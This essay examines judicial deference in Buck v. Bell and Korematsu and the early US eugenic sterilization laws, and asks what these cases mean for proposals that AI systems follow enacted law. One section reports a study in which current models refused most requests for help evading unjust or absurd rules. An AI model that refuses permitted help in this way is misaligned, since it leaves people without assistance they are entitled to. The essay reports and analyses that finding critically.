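# Judicial deference that upheld injustice: Buck v. Bell, Korematsu, and the case for AI following enacted law

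## What judicial deference is, and why it is proposed for AI

Judicial deference is the practice by which a court accepts another body's judgment on a question instead of deciding it afresh. Two US Supreme Court rulings show how much harm this can allow. In *Buck v. Bell*, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes (1927) deferred to the Virginia legislature and upheld a law that let the state sterilize people in its institutions, along with an order to sterilize Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had labelled "feeble-minded" (a loose period term for people they judged mentally or socially deficient). In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Court deferred to the army and upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, an American citizen of Japanese descent who had stayed in San Leandro, California, after a general ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry out of the area.

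Several groups of researchers propose that AI systems be guided by enacted law, meaning rules made by a legislature or by officials acting under its authority, because people disagree so deeply about morals. This is also a form of deference, and an obvious objection is that enacted law authorized forced sterilization in Virginia in 1927. Judging that objection requires knowing what the courts in these cases were asked to do and what they declined to do.

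### Judicial review and its limits

American courts have the power of judicial review, which lets them refuse to apply a law or order when deciding a case because it violates the constitution. They can use this power only after someone sues or is prosecuted.

The opposing consideration is the police power, a state's general power to legislate for health, safety, morals and welfare. It is the legal basis for quarantines and building codes, and it was the basis for Virginia's sterilization law.

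The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868 after the Civil War, limits that power. It forbids a state to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law, or to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. Due process most obviously means fair procedure, such as notice, a hearing and a chance to appeal. Courts have also read it as a limit on substance, which makes some intrusions unconstitutional however fair the hearing was. The distinction mattered in Carrie Buck's case because Virginia's statute provided for notice, a hearing before a board and appeals through the state courts, and Holmes found nothing wrong with these procedures. Her remaining due process claim was that the state lacked a good enough reason for the operation itself.

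Equal protection concerns how a law distinguishes between people. Buck's side argued that Virginia sterilized inmates of certain institutions but not the far larger number of similar people outside them. Korematsu also objected to a distinction, in his case one based on ancestry, but the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection clause binds the states, and the army is federal. The nearest guarantee was the due process clause of the Fifth Amendment, which has no equal protection clause.

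### Thayer's clear-mistake rule

Judicial deference means that a court with the power to void a bad law holds back from doing so. The classic American argument for it is an 1893 essay by the Harvard law professor James Bradley Thayer, *The Origin and Scope of the American Doctrine of Constitutional Law*. Thayer argued that an ordinary mistake by the lawmakers does not entitle a court to disregard a statute. The mistake must be "a very clear one", which no rational person could dispute.

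Thayer's rule requires more of a judge than caution. A judge who has studied the statute and the constitution and concluded that the statute is unconstitutional must still decide whether a reasonable legislature could have concluded otherwise. Thayer thought this was the momentous question. He held that "whatever choice is rational is constitutional", so if a reasonable legislature could have thought the statute constitutional, the judge must apply it even though he believes it is invalid.

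Thayer argued that a legislature must decide that the constitution allows a law before passing it. Most of those decisions never come before a judge, because a lawsuit needs a private person with something to gain from it. In practice, then, the constitution lets the legislature interpret its own powers first, and Thayer thought this interpretation deserved respect on grounds of law and policy, apart from courtesy. He added that constitutional language often has more than one sensible meaning, and that in those cases he saw no basis for holding the legislature to the meaning a judge happens to prefer.

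Thayer also wanted the public to grasp how much "possible harm and evil" the system leaves legislatures free to do, so that voters would hold their lawmakers responsible. He thought courts could do little to save a people from ruin. Although he was not writing about sterilization, he saw and accepted that some harmful laws would survive review, so *Buck* cannot be dismissed as the kind of case he failed to foresee.

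The rule's origins are more sympathetic than this may suggest. Moyn and Stern (2025), in *To Save Democracy from Juristocracy*, reconstruct them from Thayer's notes. In the summer of 1883, Thayer came home from England, where he had watched the debate over a bill that nearly doubled the electorate. That October, the Supreme Court struck down the Civil Rights Act of 1875, a federal statute against racial discrimination. By the following April, Thayer had set out his rule in *The Nation*. Judicial deference in its modern American form thus began partly as a protest against judges who had voided a civil rights law. It rested on a theory Moyn and Stern call "educative democracy," which holds that a mass electorate will make mistakes but will learn from them better than any governing elite would.

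That theory is weakest when the people harmed by a mistake cannot correct it by voting. An inmate of a state institution can do little to teach the majority anything. Thayer is also an imperfect authority for deferring to Virginia, because his main concern was the power of Congress. He was much more willing to let courts review state laws, although Moyn and Stern note that he wavered on this.

Critics have disputed both the rule's historical basis and its effectiveness. Many judges around the time of the founding did write that they would void only laws in "manifest contradiction" with the constitution, but Law & Liberty's *Why Thayer is Clearly Mistaken about Judicial Restraint* argues that Thayer misunderstood what they meant. Moyn and Stern share Thayer's goal but think his remedy failed, because the problem was one of institutional power and needed an institutional remedy. Thayer instead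 borrowed the clear-error standard from the law of evidence, where it governed the review of fact-finding, and applied it to the limits on self-government. This left judges to restrain themselves, and they can praise restraint in one case and abandon it in the next.

The rule nevertheless influenced several of the most admired judges of the next half-century, including Holmes, Louis Brandeis and Felix Frankfurter. Holmes wrote the opinion in *Buck*, and Frankfurter wrote a separate opinion in *Korematsu* supporting the army's order.

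### How hard a court looks

American judges now require more justification from the government in some constitutional challenges than in others. Under rational basis review, the most lenient standard, they uphold a law if a legislature could reasonably have thought it served a legitimate aim. Under strict scrutiny, the most demanding, the government must show that the law serves a compelling aim and is closely fitted to it.

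The standard of review largely determines who bears the risk that a legislature is wrong. Suppose a state law forces bus drivers to retire at seventy. Under rational basis review, the state will almost certainly win, because a legislature could reasonably think that reflexes slow with age. It does not matter that many drivers of seventy-two are safe or that an annual test would identify the unsafe ones more accurately. Now suppose the law sorts drivers by race, based on accident statistics. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to prove its case, and it would probably lose because it could test drivers individually instead.

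The tiers of scrutiny were not settled when the Court heard Carrie Buck's case, so it would be an anachronism to say that Holmes picked the wrong one. Judges still disagreed about how far to defer to legislatures, and Holmes favored deference. The Court of that period could be very aggressive towards state laws, as when it struck down a limit on bakers' working hours in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), over Holmes's dissent. A rational basis test became the default only with what Moyn and Stern describe as the constitutional revolution of 1937, with closer scrutiny kept for exceptional situations. According to a textbook note from Oxford University Press (2013), *Korematsu* was the first case in which the Court announced heightened scrutiny for racial discrimination.

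*Korematsu* also shows that a court can announce a strict test and still defer to the government on the facts that decide whether the government passes it. The U.S. Supreme Court called for "the most rigid scrutiny" of laws that restrict a single racial group, then accepted the army's account of why the order was necessary.

### Moral choices, facts and emergencies

A court can defer to different kinds of judgment. It may accept a legislature's moral choice, for instance that public welfare justifies overriding a person's wish to have children. It may accept a legislature's finding of fact, such as that a given mental condition is hereditary. Or it may accept an executive officer's claim of urgent need, such as a general's claim that an invasion threatens and there is no time to question people one by one.

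The case for accepting each of these is different. Evidence cannot settle a moral choice, and the argument for deferring to legislators on one is that voters can remove them but cannot remove a federal judge. Thayer's argument fits this kind of deference best. On factual questions, a legislature may be better equipped than a court to hold hearings and commission studies. But being elected does not give legislators knowledge of genetics, and their vote does not make a statute's assumptions about heredity true. A judge can ask what evidence supported those assumptions.

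The argument for deferring to a claim of urgent need is that the officer has secret information that the court lacks, and that delay may be deadly. But the need can pass, and Korematsu argued that all danger of a Japanese invasion of the West Coast had passed by May 1942, when the army issued the order. Thayer's reasoning supports this kind of deference only indirectly, because voters don't elect generals. The majority in *Korematsu* made the connection by pointing out that Congress, which is elected, had chosen to trust the military leaders with the decision.

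Real cases mix these objects together. Holmes relied on both the legislature's general declarations and a trial court's findings about Carrie Buck, and wrote that he could not say "as matter of law" that the grounds for sterilization did not exist, which is a much weaker claim than saying that they did. Such double negatives are typical of deferential opinions, and readers can easily mistake a judge's finding that a belief is permissible for a finding that it is true.

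A court can defer to a measure without approving of it. In his *Korematsu* opinion, Frankfurter wrote that finding no constitutional bar to the army's measures did not mean endorsing them. The distinction is real, whether or not it works as a defence, because a deferring court rules on its own power and does not decide whether the measure is right.

### Three ways for an AI to rely on enacted law

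An AI system differs from a judge because people ask it moral questions directly and also ask it to do things. If it defaults to enacted law, it treats the law in force as settling what it should say or do unless something displaces it. That can happen in three ways, which differ widely, as an imaginary city ordinance against handing out food in public parks shows.

If a city bans feeding hungry people in the park, an AI that treats law as the answer to moral questions would tell a user that feeding them is wrong because the city has forbidden it. Few people defend the idea in this form, but a softer version has supporters. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI*, proposes it. The legal scholar John Nay concedes that law reflects the history of political power but still calls it "the most democratic encapsulation" of the values of the governed.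 *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) quotes him with approval.

Or a charity might tell an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to arrange a food delivery to the park. Here the law can limit what the agent itself does. The agent declines to place the order, whatever it would say about the ordinance if asked. O'Keefe and colleagues defend this model under the name law-following AI, an agent designed to refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means. They explicitly leave room for such an agent to do its own moral reasoning.

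Finally, the user might ask how to hand out sandwiches without being noticed by a park warden. The AI would not be handing out anything itself, but it may treat the ordinance as a reason to refuse to help someone else break it. Current models often refuse in this way. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison (2026) tested 18 model configurations with requests for help in evading rules that did not deserve compliance, for example because they were unjust, absurd, or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of the time.

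A designer can adopt any one of these defaults without the others. An agent might strictly obey the law and still tell a user that the law is cruel. Much of the argument over *Buck* and *Korematsu* as lessons for AI depends on which default a critic rejects.

### Why law appeals to designers

The appeal of having AI follow the law is clearest when compared with the alternative, in which the company that builds a system chooses its values. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Google's Gemini image generator, which was tuned to show a wider range of people and in early 2024 produced racially diverse "1943 German soldiers". The episode fed a suspicion that AI products reflect the politics of their makers. Those makers are a small, unelected group, and Thayer had roughly the same complaint about judges.

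Enacted law has a better claim to represent everyone, at least in a democracy. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on using legal rules, methods and concepts to guide AI behaviour, points out that people who cannot agree whether an act is right often have a formal procedure for determining whether it is lawful. Members of the public can lobby a legislator or comment on a draft regulation, but they have had almost no comparable say in the documents that companies write to shape their models. When a legislature repeals a statute, the standard that the AI should follow also changes, without a laboratory having to reassess public opinion.

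Using law as a standard for AI also has practical advantages. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, observe that lawyers broadly agree on where to find the law, in constitutions, statutes and decided cases, but no list of moral principles is nearly as widely accepted. Legal prohibitions also tend to be more exact than moral ones, and courts exist to settle what they mean. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues acknowledge, however, that law is "certainly not a complete guide to moral behavior", and Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI, necessary but insufficient.

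O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law is legitimate partly because of its checks, including judicial review for constitutionality. That check formally operated in *Buck* and *Korematsu*, since both cases reached the Supreme Court, but the Court deferred. An AI that then accepted the law because the courts had upheld it would have been relying on a judgment that the judges had largely declined to make.

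## The first sterilization laws and the courts that struck them down, 1907 to 1925

Eugenics was a programme for improving a population's heredity by controlling who has children. American eugenicists of the early twentieth century believed that low intelligence, insanity, epilepsy and criminality ran in families, that people with these traits had many children, and that taxpayers were supporting more of them every year. Biologists had rediscovered Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance in 1900, which gave these beliefs the standing of a new science.

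*Eugenical Sterilization in the United States* (Laughlin, 1922) is the fullest record of the early laws. It reprinted the statutes, veto messages and court opinions for legislators and judges to use. Its author, Harry Laughlin, ran the Eugenics Record Office, a research centre on Long Island, and wanted the laws to succeed. The chief justice of Chicago's Municipal Court wrote the introduction, in which he warned that hereditary decline would end popular government and quoted the economist Irving Fisher's promise that eugenics would lower taxes.

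The editors' introduction to a classroom edition of Holmes's *Buck* opinion lists Theodore Roosevelt, W. E. B. Du Bois, Margaret Sanger, the president of Stanford University and the National Federation of Women's Clubs among the supporters of eugenics. Many of them saw it as a progressive reform that applied science to the public good. Some clergy also supported eugenics, and Teaching American History's *The Progressive Era* includes a 1913 newspaper article headed "Pastors for Eugenics". Most organized opposition came from Catholics and conservative Protestants.

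### Indiana's law and its successors

Harry Sharp, the surgeon at an Indiana state reformatory, began performing vasectomies in 1899. He had operated on 176 men by the time the state legislature passed the country's first sterilization statute in 1907. Laughlin reports that these men wanted the operation, though they were prisoners awaiting release.

Under the 1907 law, each state institution that held "confirmed criminals, idiots, imbeciles and rapists" had to appoint two outside surgeons to work with its own physician. They examined inmates and reported to the institution's managers. If the surgeons and managers agreed that an inmate should not have children and was unlikely to improve, the surgeons could operate. Each surgeon could charge up to three dollars for the consultation. The statute gave the inmate no hearing or appeal.

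Fifteen states had passed sterilization laws by 1922, and their terms varied considerably. Washington and Nevada made sterilization an extra punishment for rapists and habitual criminals. California let a state commission sterilize asylum patients before discharge, with or without their consent. Iowa's 1913 statute covered drunkards, "drug fiends", epileptics and syphilitics in public institutions, and required the operation for anyone twice convicted of a felony.

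Legislators generally passed these bills by wide margins. New York's passed the state senate 48 to 0. New Jersey's passed 33 to 6 in one house and 12 to 0 in the other, and Governor Woodrow Wilson signed it. The New Jersey act opened with the statement that heredity "plays a most important part" in transmitting "feeble-mindedness", epilepsy and criminal tendencies, so the legislature had in effect voted on a scientific claim.

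### Governors and voters who refused

In 1905 Pennsylvania's legislature passed the first sterilization bill to reach a governor, "An Act for the prevention of idiocy". It would have let surgeons at institutions for "idiots and imbecile children" use whatever operation they thought "safest and most effective". Governor Samuel Pennypacker vetoed it. He said that the safest and most effective method would be "to cut the heads off the inmates", and that the bill's wording allowed this.

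His other arguments hold up well. Parents had entrusted these children to the state for training, and the bill let surgeons experiment on them without anyone's consent. Nobody knew most of the causes of the condition. If the aim was to prevent births, operating on the inmates made little sense, because staff already watched them and kept them apart. He had heard that one institution had three births in ten years.

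Governors vetoed five more bills by 1921, in Oregon, Vermont, Nebraska, Idaho and again in Pennsylvania. Nebraska's governor called the idea more fitting to "the pagan age" than to Christianity. Thayer had hoped that voters would correct their lawmakers' mistakes, and Oregon's voters did so in a 1913 referendum, rejecting a sterilization law by 53,319 votes to 41,767. Four years later the legislature passed another one.

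### Nine laws in court

Between 1912 and 1925 courts ruled on nine sterilization statutes. They struck down seven and upheld two, although the U.S. Supreme Court later set aside one of the seven rulings because the case had become moot.

| Case | Court | Year | Outcome | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *State v. Feilen* | Washington Supreme Court | 1912 | Upheld | Vasectomy is not a cruel punishment |
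| *Smith v. Board of Examiners* | New Jersey Supreme Court | 1913 | Struck down | Equal protection |
| *Davis v. Berry* | Federal district court, Iowa | 1914 | Struck down; set aside as moot in 1917 | Due process; cruel and unusual punishment; punishment without trial |
| *Haynes v. Lapeer Circuit Judge* | Michigan Supreme Court | 1918 | Struck down | Equal protection |
| *Osborn v. Thomson* | New York trial court, affirmed on appeal | 1918 | Struck down | Equal protection |
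| *Mickle v. Henrichs* | Federal district court, Nevada | 1918 | Struck down | Unusual punishment under the state constitution |
| *Williams v. Smith* | Indiana Supreme Court | 1921 | Struck down | Due process |
| *Cline v. State Board of Eugenics* | County circuit court, Oregon | 1921 | Struck down | Due process |
| *Smith v. Command* | Michigan Supreme Court | 1925 | Upheld | Police power |

*Feilen* was the most deferential of the early rulings. A jury had convicted Peter Feilen of raping a girl under ten, and the trial judge sentenced him to life imprisonment and a vasectomy. Feilen argued that the operation was a cruel punishment. The Washington court answered that the legislature could have prescribed death for his crime, and that judges should disturb its choice of penalties only in extreme cases. The court also deferred to a factual finding about pain that it only presumed the legislature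 had made, saying that the legislature had "doubtless considered" the question. The court's own evidence came largely from a magazine article that quoted Sharp, the Indiana surgeon, saying that the operation took about three minutes.

A year later, in *Smith v. Board of Examiners of Feeble-Minded* (1913), the New Jersey Supreme Court became the first court in the country to hold a sterilization law unconstitutional, according to the University of Vermont. A state board had ordered surgeons to cut or remove the fallopian tubes of Alice Smith, an epileptic woman in a state institution who had gone five years without a seizure. Justice Garrison pointed out that this meant deep abdominal surgery under an anaesthetic that staff would have to force on her.

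Garrison then wrote that such a power would open a field of legislation "to which it would be difficult to assign a legal limit". If the state could sterilize epileptics for the good of society, it could do the same to people with tuberculosis or syphilis, which, unlike epilepsy, are contagious. A legislature might apply the same reasoning to race, he wrote, or might decide to sterilize people because the population was outgrowing its food supply.

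But Garrison did not decide whether the state had this power. He chose a ground with smaller consequences, equal protection. The law applied only to epileptics in public institutions, who were far fewer than those outside and had almost no opportunity to have children. He called the statute's purpose worthy and said his ruling was no reflection on its merits.

The Michigan Supreme Court followed him in the case of Nora Reynolds, an inmate whom a state home wanted to sterilize. The court assumed for the sake of argument that the police power extended to selective breeding, but struck the law down because it covered only inmates. The lower-court judge had thought the law's aims commendable. Even the state's attorney general agreed that the classification was arbitrary.

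This objection protected Smith and Reynolds, but it was a fragile protection for anyone else. A legislature could meet it by sterilizing more people.

Courts also struck down sterilization laws on due process grounds. Indiana's law failed in 1921 because inmates had no hearing. Oregon's failed the same year in a county court, even though it let an inmate appeal to a court and have the case tried afresh. In Iowa, the parole board ordered vasectomies for 23 prisoners because each had two felony convictions. One of them, Rudolph Davis, learned of his only after the board had met in private. Felonies in Iowa included breaking an electric globe and unfastening a strap in a harness. Three federal judges blocked Davis's operation. Judge McPherson compared the statute to a farmer's choice of breeding animals and wrote that the humiliation it imposed "belongs to the dark ages". His colleague Judge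 Smith preferred to rest the case on the missing hearing.

McPherson also called the law a bill of attainder, a legislative act that punishes people without trial. His opinion was the most openly moral of the group and the only one that did not last. The parole board had already shelved its order when the judges ruled, and Iowa repealed the statute the following year. In 1917 the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot. Holmes wrote that short opinion, so he had encountered a compulsory sterilization law ten years before *Buck* without having to give his view of it. The Court later cited McPherson's ruling in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942) on an inmate's right to be heard.

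Iowa's attorney general, George Cosson, had asked the justices to do more than dismiss the case. He complained that some lower court had struck down almost every social or moral reform of the previous decade, and that angry voters in six states had responded by adopting the recall of judges. He saw the Iowa ruling as another example of judges obstructing reform. His complaint was true of many courts in the *Lochner* period. It also shows how a reformer saw the case for deference in 1916, when sterilization was one of the reforms.

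None of the seven rulings against the laws depended on finding that states could never sterilize people for their heredity. The judges in those cases mostly objected to whom the laws covered and how officials chose people to sterilize, and several took care to praise the goal. A court struck down Nevada's law partly because the state's constitution banned punishments that were either cruel or unusual, while Washington's banned only cruel ones.

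Michigan's legislature adapted by passing a new act in 1923 that had a judge, rather than the institution's board, order sterilizations. Chief Justice McDonald described the case that tested it, in which a father, with the mother's consent, asked a probate court to order the sterilization of their sixteen-year-old son, Willie Smith, whom the court had found "feeble-minded". The Michigan Supreme Court upheld the revised law in 1925.

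Litigation also came late in some states and never in others. No one was sterilized under the New Jersey or Nevada laws before the courts intervened, and surgeons performed only one operation under Michigan's first law. But Oregon had sterilized 127 people by 1921, 66 of them by castration. In Indiana, Sharp operated on another 118 men at his reformatory after the 1907 act passed. The operations ended when a new governor, Thomas Marshall, took office in 1909, twelve years before the court ruled. California gave patients very little procedural protection, and Laughlin records no court challenge there before 1922.

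### What the science could support

In New York the judge took evidence on whether sterilization would do any good. The state's board of examiners had chosen Frank Osborn for a test case. He was a physically strong 22-year-old in a state asylum, and testers had given him a mental age of eight. Rudd (1918), in *Osborn v. Thomson*, summarized the testimony, which weakened the board's case. One board member had never performed a vasectomy for sterilization, and another had never seen one and admitted he had not studied the question.

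The asylum's superintendent, Charles Bernstein, said he would not recommend the operation for any of his 1,300 patients. He expected that sterilized people would need just as much supervision and that promiscuity and disease would increase if the state released them. The superintendent of the Massachusetts school for the "feeble-minded" knew of no factual medical report supporting the claims made for Indiana's programme.

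Two of the witnesses were prominent eugenicists. Charles Davenport, the director of the Eugenics Record Office and Laughlin's superior, testified that he had not advocated vasectomy and preferred to keep the sexes apart. Bleecker Van Wagenen had chaired a national committee, with Laughlin as secretary, on "cutting off the defective germ-plasm" of the population. He said he would never recommend the operation without the patient's consent. Rudd found that neither the known facts nor any hope of future benefit justified sterilizing Osborn. He also held the statute unconstitutional on the same ground as Garrison. An appeals court affirmed unanimously, and in 1920 the legislature repealed the law with no votes against.

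There was also a mathematical objection, which applied even if the eugenicists were right about heredity. In 1917 the Cambridge geneticist R. C. Punnett started from their simplest premise, that "feeble-mindedness" comes from one recessive gene. If so, a person has the condition only if they inherit a defective copy from each parent, and someone with one defective copy is a healthy carrier.

Let q be the proportion of all copies of the gene that are defective. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, a fraction q² of the population has the condition and 2q(1 − q) are carriers. Now suppose the state prevents every affected person from having children. The remaining parents make up 1 − q² of the population, and the only defective copies among them are in carriers, who have one each. The proportion in the next generation is therefore

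q(1 − q) / (1 − q²) = q / (1 + q).

Each generation adds exactly 1 to 1/q, which gives the general formula

q(n) = q(0) / (1 + n q(0)).

If 1 person in 100 is affected at the start, q(0) is 0.1 and 1/q(0) is 10. To reduce the condition to 1 in 1,000, q must fall to about 0.0316, where 1/q is 31.6. That takes about 22 generations, or roughly 550 years at 25 years per generation. To reduce it to 1 in 10,000, 1/q must reach 100, which takes 90 generations, or roughly 2,250 years.

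Progress is slow because most of the defective copies are in healthy people. In a population of 10,000 at the starting point, 100 people are affected and 1,800 are carriers, who have nine-tenths of the defective copies. When the condition has fallen to 1 in 10,000, there are about 200 carriers for each affected person.

The calculated reduction in the first generation, from 100 affected people in 10,000 to about 83, assumes a programme that finds every affected person in the country. Actual statutes mostly covered inmates. As Pennypacker and Garrison had both noticed, inmates were hardly having children anyway, and sterilizing someone who would have had no children does not change q.

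The premise was also doubtful, and some geneticists said so in print before *Buck*. Thomas Hunt Morgan, then the leading American geneticist, wrote in *Evolution and Genetics* (1925) that it was extravagant to claim a single gene for a condition that nobody had properly defined. Herbert Spencer Jennings of Johns Hopkins attacked the idea of one gene for each trait in *Prometheus*, also published in 1925. They were exceptions, as Cohen writes in *Imbeciles*, a history of the Buck case, that scientists generally kept silent in the movement's early years. The biologist Raymond Pearl, a former supporter, published a widely noticed attack on eugenic science in the autumn of 1927, months after the Supreme Court ruled.

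### Laughlin's model law

Laughlin treated the court defeats as drafting problems. According to Wellerstein's *Harry Laughlin's "Model Eugenical Sterilization Law"*, Laughlin wanted to know why most states other than California used their statutes so little, and he concluded that many of the laws were unconstitutional or too confusing to apply. His 1922 book therefore included a complete model statute, with an answer to each kind of objection.

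To meet the equal protection objection, the model law covered everyone in the state, inside or outside an institution, whatever their race, sex or wealth. To satisfy due process, it created a "State Eugenicist" who had to bring evidence to a court. The court would notify the person, hold a hearing, appoint a lawyer at public expense if necessary, and allow an appeal. Either side could demand a jury of six, which would decide by majority vote. To avoid the ban on cruel punishments, Laughlin specified that the law had "absolutely no punitive element".

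These safeguards offered real protection against a careless or malicious official, but not against a false theory of heredity, because the court's task was to decide whether a person fitted the statute's definitions. Those definitions were broad. The "socially inadequate classes" included the blind, the deaf, the "deformed", orphans, the homeless and paupers. They also included people with tuberculosis or syphilis, the two diseases Garrison had used in 1913 to show how far the power might extend. Epileptics were included too, and Wellerstein notes that Laughlin himself had epilepsy.

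A person outside these classes could still qualify for sterilization if at least half of their possible children would inherit a gene for a serious defect, even if the children never showed it. Under the one-gene theory, this includes every healthy carrier, since a carrier passes on the defective copy half the time. In Punnett's starting population, the definition would cover 19 people in every 100, only one of whom had the condition. Officials could not have found most carriers, because they had no test and would have had to rely on pedigrees. Still, including carriers was the logical next step after courts had objected that the laws covered too few people and calculations had shown that sterilizing only the affected would take centuries to work.

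Laughlin was less sure whether a state could sterilize people with hereditary conditions in its institutions but not similar people outside them. He thought future litigation would have to settle this. Virginia's 1924 Act, which drew on his model law but applied only to inmates, put the question before the courts.

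## Buck v. Bell, 1924 to 1927

Three men who had known one another for years produced Virginia's sterilization law and the lawsuit that tested it. Albert Priddy ran the State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded, near Lynchburg. Aubrey Strode, a lawyer and state senator, had led the campaign to found the Colony and later drafted the sterilization law. Irving Whitehead had grown up on the farm next to Strode's and sat on the Colony's first board of directors, which hired Priddy. In court, Strode represented the Colony and Whitehead represented Carrie Buck. Much of the evidence about their dealings comes from *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (1985), in which the legal historian Paul Lombardo drew on Strode's private papers and the Colony's board minutes.

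### Priddy's operations and the 1924 Act

Priddy began sterilizing women eight years before any Virginia statute mentioned the operation. In 1916 Strode had the legislature amend the Colony's charter so that its managers could give patients whatever "moral, medical and surgical treatment" they thought proper. Days after the change took effect, Priddy asked the board to let him sterilize eight women, and Whitehead recommended that it agree. According to the minutes, the operations were "for the purpose of sterilization", so that the women could leave and earn a living. Whitehead approved the sterilization of more than two dozen women before he left the board in 1917.

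Two of them were Willie Mallory and her daughter Jessie. Richmond police had arrested the family one night in September 1916 while the father, George, was away working at a sawmill. Mallory later testified that a doctor tested her mind by asking whether there was salt in the bread, then said, "I can't get that woman in." A probation officer told him to write that she could not control her nerves. Priddy sterilized both women at the Colony. In the damages suit that followed, he told the court that Mallory had requested the operation and would probably have died without it. The jury believed him, but according to a later account, the judge warned him to stop sterilizing patients until the law changed.

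Priddy then recorded "pelvic disease" as the reason for each operation and sought a statute. His first bill won a single vote. Strode, back from the army, reported that courts in several states had struck down such laws, and the idea lapsed until Virginia ran short of money. In September 1923 Governor E. Lee Trinkle told the board overseeing the state hospitals that the state's finances were critical. The board and the governor settled on sterilization as one way to free beds. Strode wrote the bill, and only two legislators voted against it.

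The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to provide for the sexual sterilization of inmates* (1924) covered five state institutions. A superintendent who wanted to sterilize an inmate had to petition the institution's own board of directors and give the inmate thirty days' notice. If the inmate had no guardian, a court had to appoint one. The board then held a hearing, which the inmate could attend with a lawyer. Before ordering the operation, the board had to find that the inmate was insane, "idiotic, imbecile, feeble-minded or epileptic", and that "by the laws of heredity" he or she would probably have "socially inadequate" children with the same affliction. It also had to find that the operation would not harm the inmate's general health and would benefit the inmate and society. Either side could appeal to the county's circuit court and then ask Virginia's highest court to hear the case.

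Laughlin's model law had offered a jury and a publicly funded lawyer, but Strode's Act guaranteed neither. The Act gave legal immunity to everyone who took part in an operation, and its last clause left doctors free to perform therapeutic surgery that incidentally sterilized a patient. Both provisions were useful to a superintendent whom a patient had already sued.

### Choosing Carrie Buck

In August 1924 the Colony's board approved eighteen petitions that Priddy had brought to it. He suggested testing the Act in court before operating on anyone. The following month Strode advised that the danger of losing on due process was negligible, because he had drafted the procedure with that objection in mind. The serious weakness was equal protection, the ground on which courts in New Jersey, Michigan and New York had struck down laws limited to inmates. He advised the hospitals to wait, perhaps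 for a ruling by the U.S. Supreme Court, because operating under an unconstitutional law could expose Priddy to another lawsuit.

Cohen infers from this caution that Strode had little enthusiasm for the cause and was trying to limit the damage. The advice delayed sterilizations in Virginia by three years, and Strode hardly spoke about the subject in public after he won. But fear of liability is enough to explain the advice, and it was the reason Strode gave the board.

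Carrie Buck was eighteen. She had lived in Charlottesville with foster parents, J. T. and Alice Dobbs, from the age of three or four. She became pregnant in the summer of 1923. In a 1982 interview, nearly sixty years later, she told Lombardo that Mrs. Dobbs's nephew had raped her while Mrs. Dobbs was away. No court examined that account, but the trial record fits it. One social worker testified that Mrs. Dobbs had been away because of an illness, and another testified that Mr. Dobbs had reported the pregnancy and asked to have Carrie "sent to some institution".

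Two doctors and a justice of the peace heard the Dobbses' request on January 23, 1924, when Carrie was seven months pregnant. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould, in *Carrie Buck's Daughter* (1984), called the hearing "cursory and contradictory" after reading the transcript. Apart from Carrie's brief appearance, the only evidence was the unsupported word of her foster parents. They said at one point that her mental peculiarity dated from birth and at another that it began when she was ten or eleven, although she had not come to them until she was at least three. Nobody had yet given her an intelligence test, although a 1916 Virginia statute made one part of the commitment procedure.

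Carrie gave birth to a daughter, Vivian, on March 28. The Dobbses kept the baby, and Carrie entered the Colony on June 4. Her mother, Emma, was already a patient there, so Priddy could present a family line to a court, with two generations in his custody and a third in Charlottesville. Lombardo thinks the illegitimate birth mattered more to Priddy than the family line did, and that Priddy treated it as proof of deficiency in itself.

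At the board's hearing in September, Strode asked Carrie whether she had anything to say. She answered, "No sir, I have not, it is up to my people." The board ordered her sterilization and told her court-appointed guardian, Robert Shelton, to hire "some competent lawyer" for an appeal. Shelton chose Whitehead. The Colony paid Whitehead's fees, which came to more than $1,000 by the end of the case.

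### The evidence at trial

The circuit court of Amherst County heard the appeal on November 18, 1924. Strode called eleven witnesses, seven of whom had never met Carrie or would not give an opinion about her mind. A nurse remembered that Carrie had written notes to boys at school. A teacher described Carrie's twelve-year-old half-sister Doris as "dull in her books", according to the background note to DocsTeach's *Testimony of Eula Wood from Hearing on Appeal* (1924).

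The evidence about Vivian came from Caroline Wilhelm, a Red Cross social worker, who had compared the baby with Mrs. Dobbs's grandchild, three days older. Wilhelm said that Vivian, then seven months old, seemed "not quite a normal baby", but she could not tell exactly what was wrong. She warned the court that knowing about the mother might have prejudiced her. Gould reports that some years later Wilhelm denied ever having examined Vivian or judged her "feeble-minded".

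Harry Laughlin sent a written deposition from New York. His *Analysis of the Hereditary Nature of Carrie Buck* took its facts from a letter by Priddy, and Laughlin never met Buck. In the letter, Priddy described her family as part of the "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class" of white Southerners. He also admitted that he could not get satisfactory data on the family, that there was "considerable doubt" whether Carrie was a Buck at all, and that as far as he knew she had shown no mental trouble in her early years.

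Laughlin reasoned that environment might explain a single "feeble-minded" child, but that heredity was overwhelmingly likely to be the cause when a "feeble-minded" mother had more than one such child. He added that Carrie had moved to a better home at four and still reached only the sixth grade. This last point was an attempt to separate heredity from upbringing, but it was a poor test because Carrie had spent only five years at school and so had advanced about one grade a year. The rest of the argument depended on labels Priddy had supplied. Laughlin protected himself by writing "granting the truth" of the facts at the start and "if true" near the end, but in between he called a non-hereditary cause "exceptionally remote".

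He also attributed the evidence of Vivian's defect to testimony that Wilhelm gave "in the proceeding committing Carrie Buck". If he meant the January hearing, that hearing took place two months before Vivian was born.

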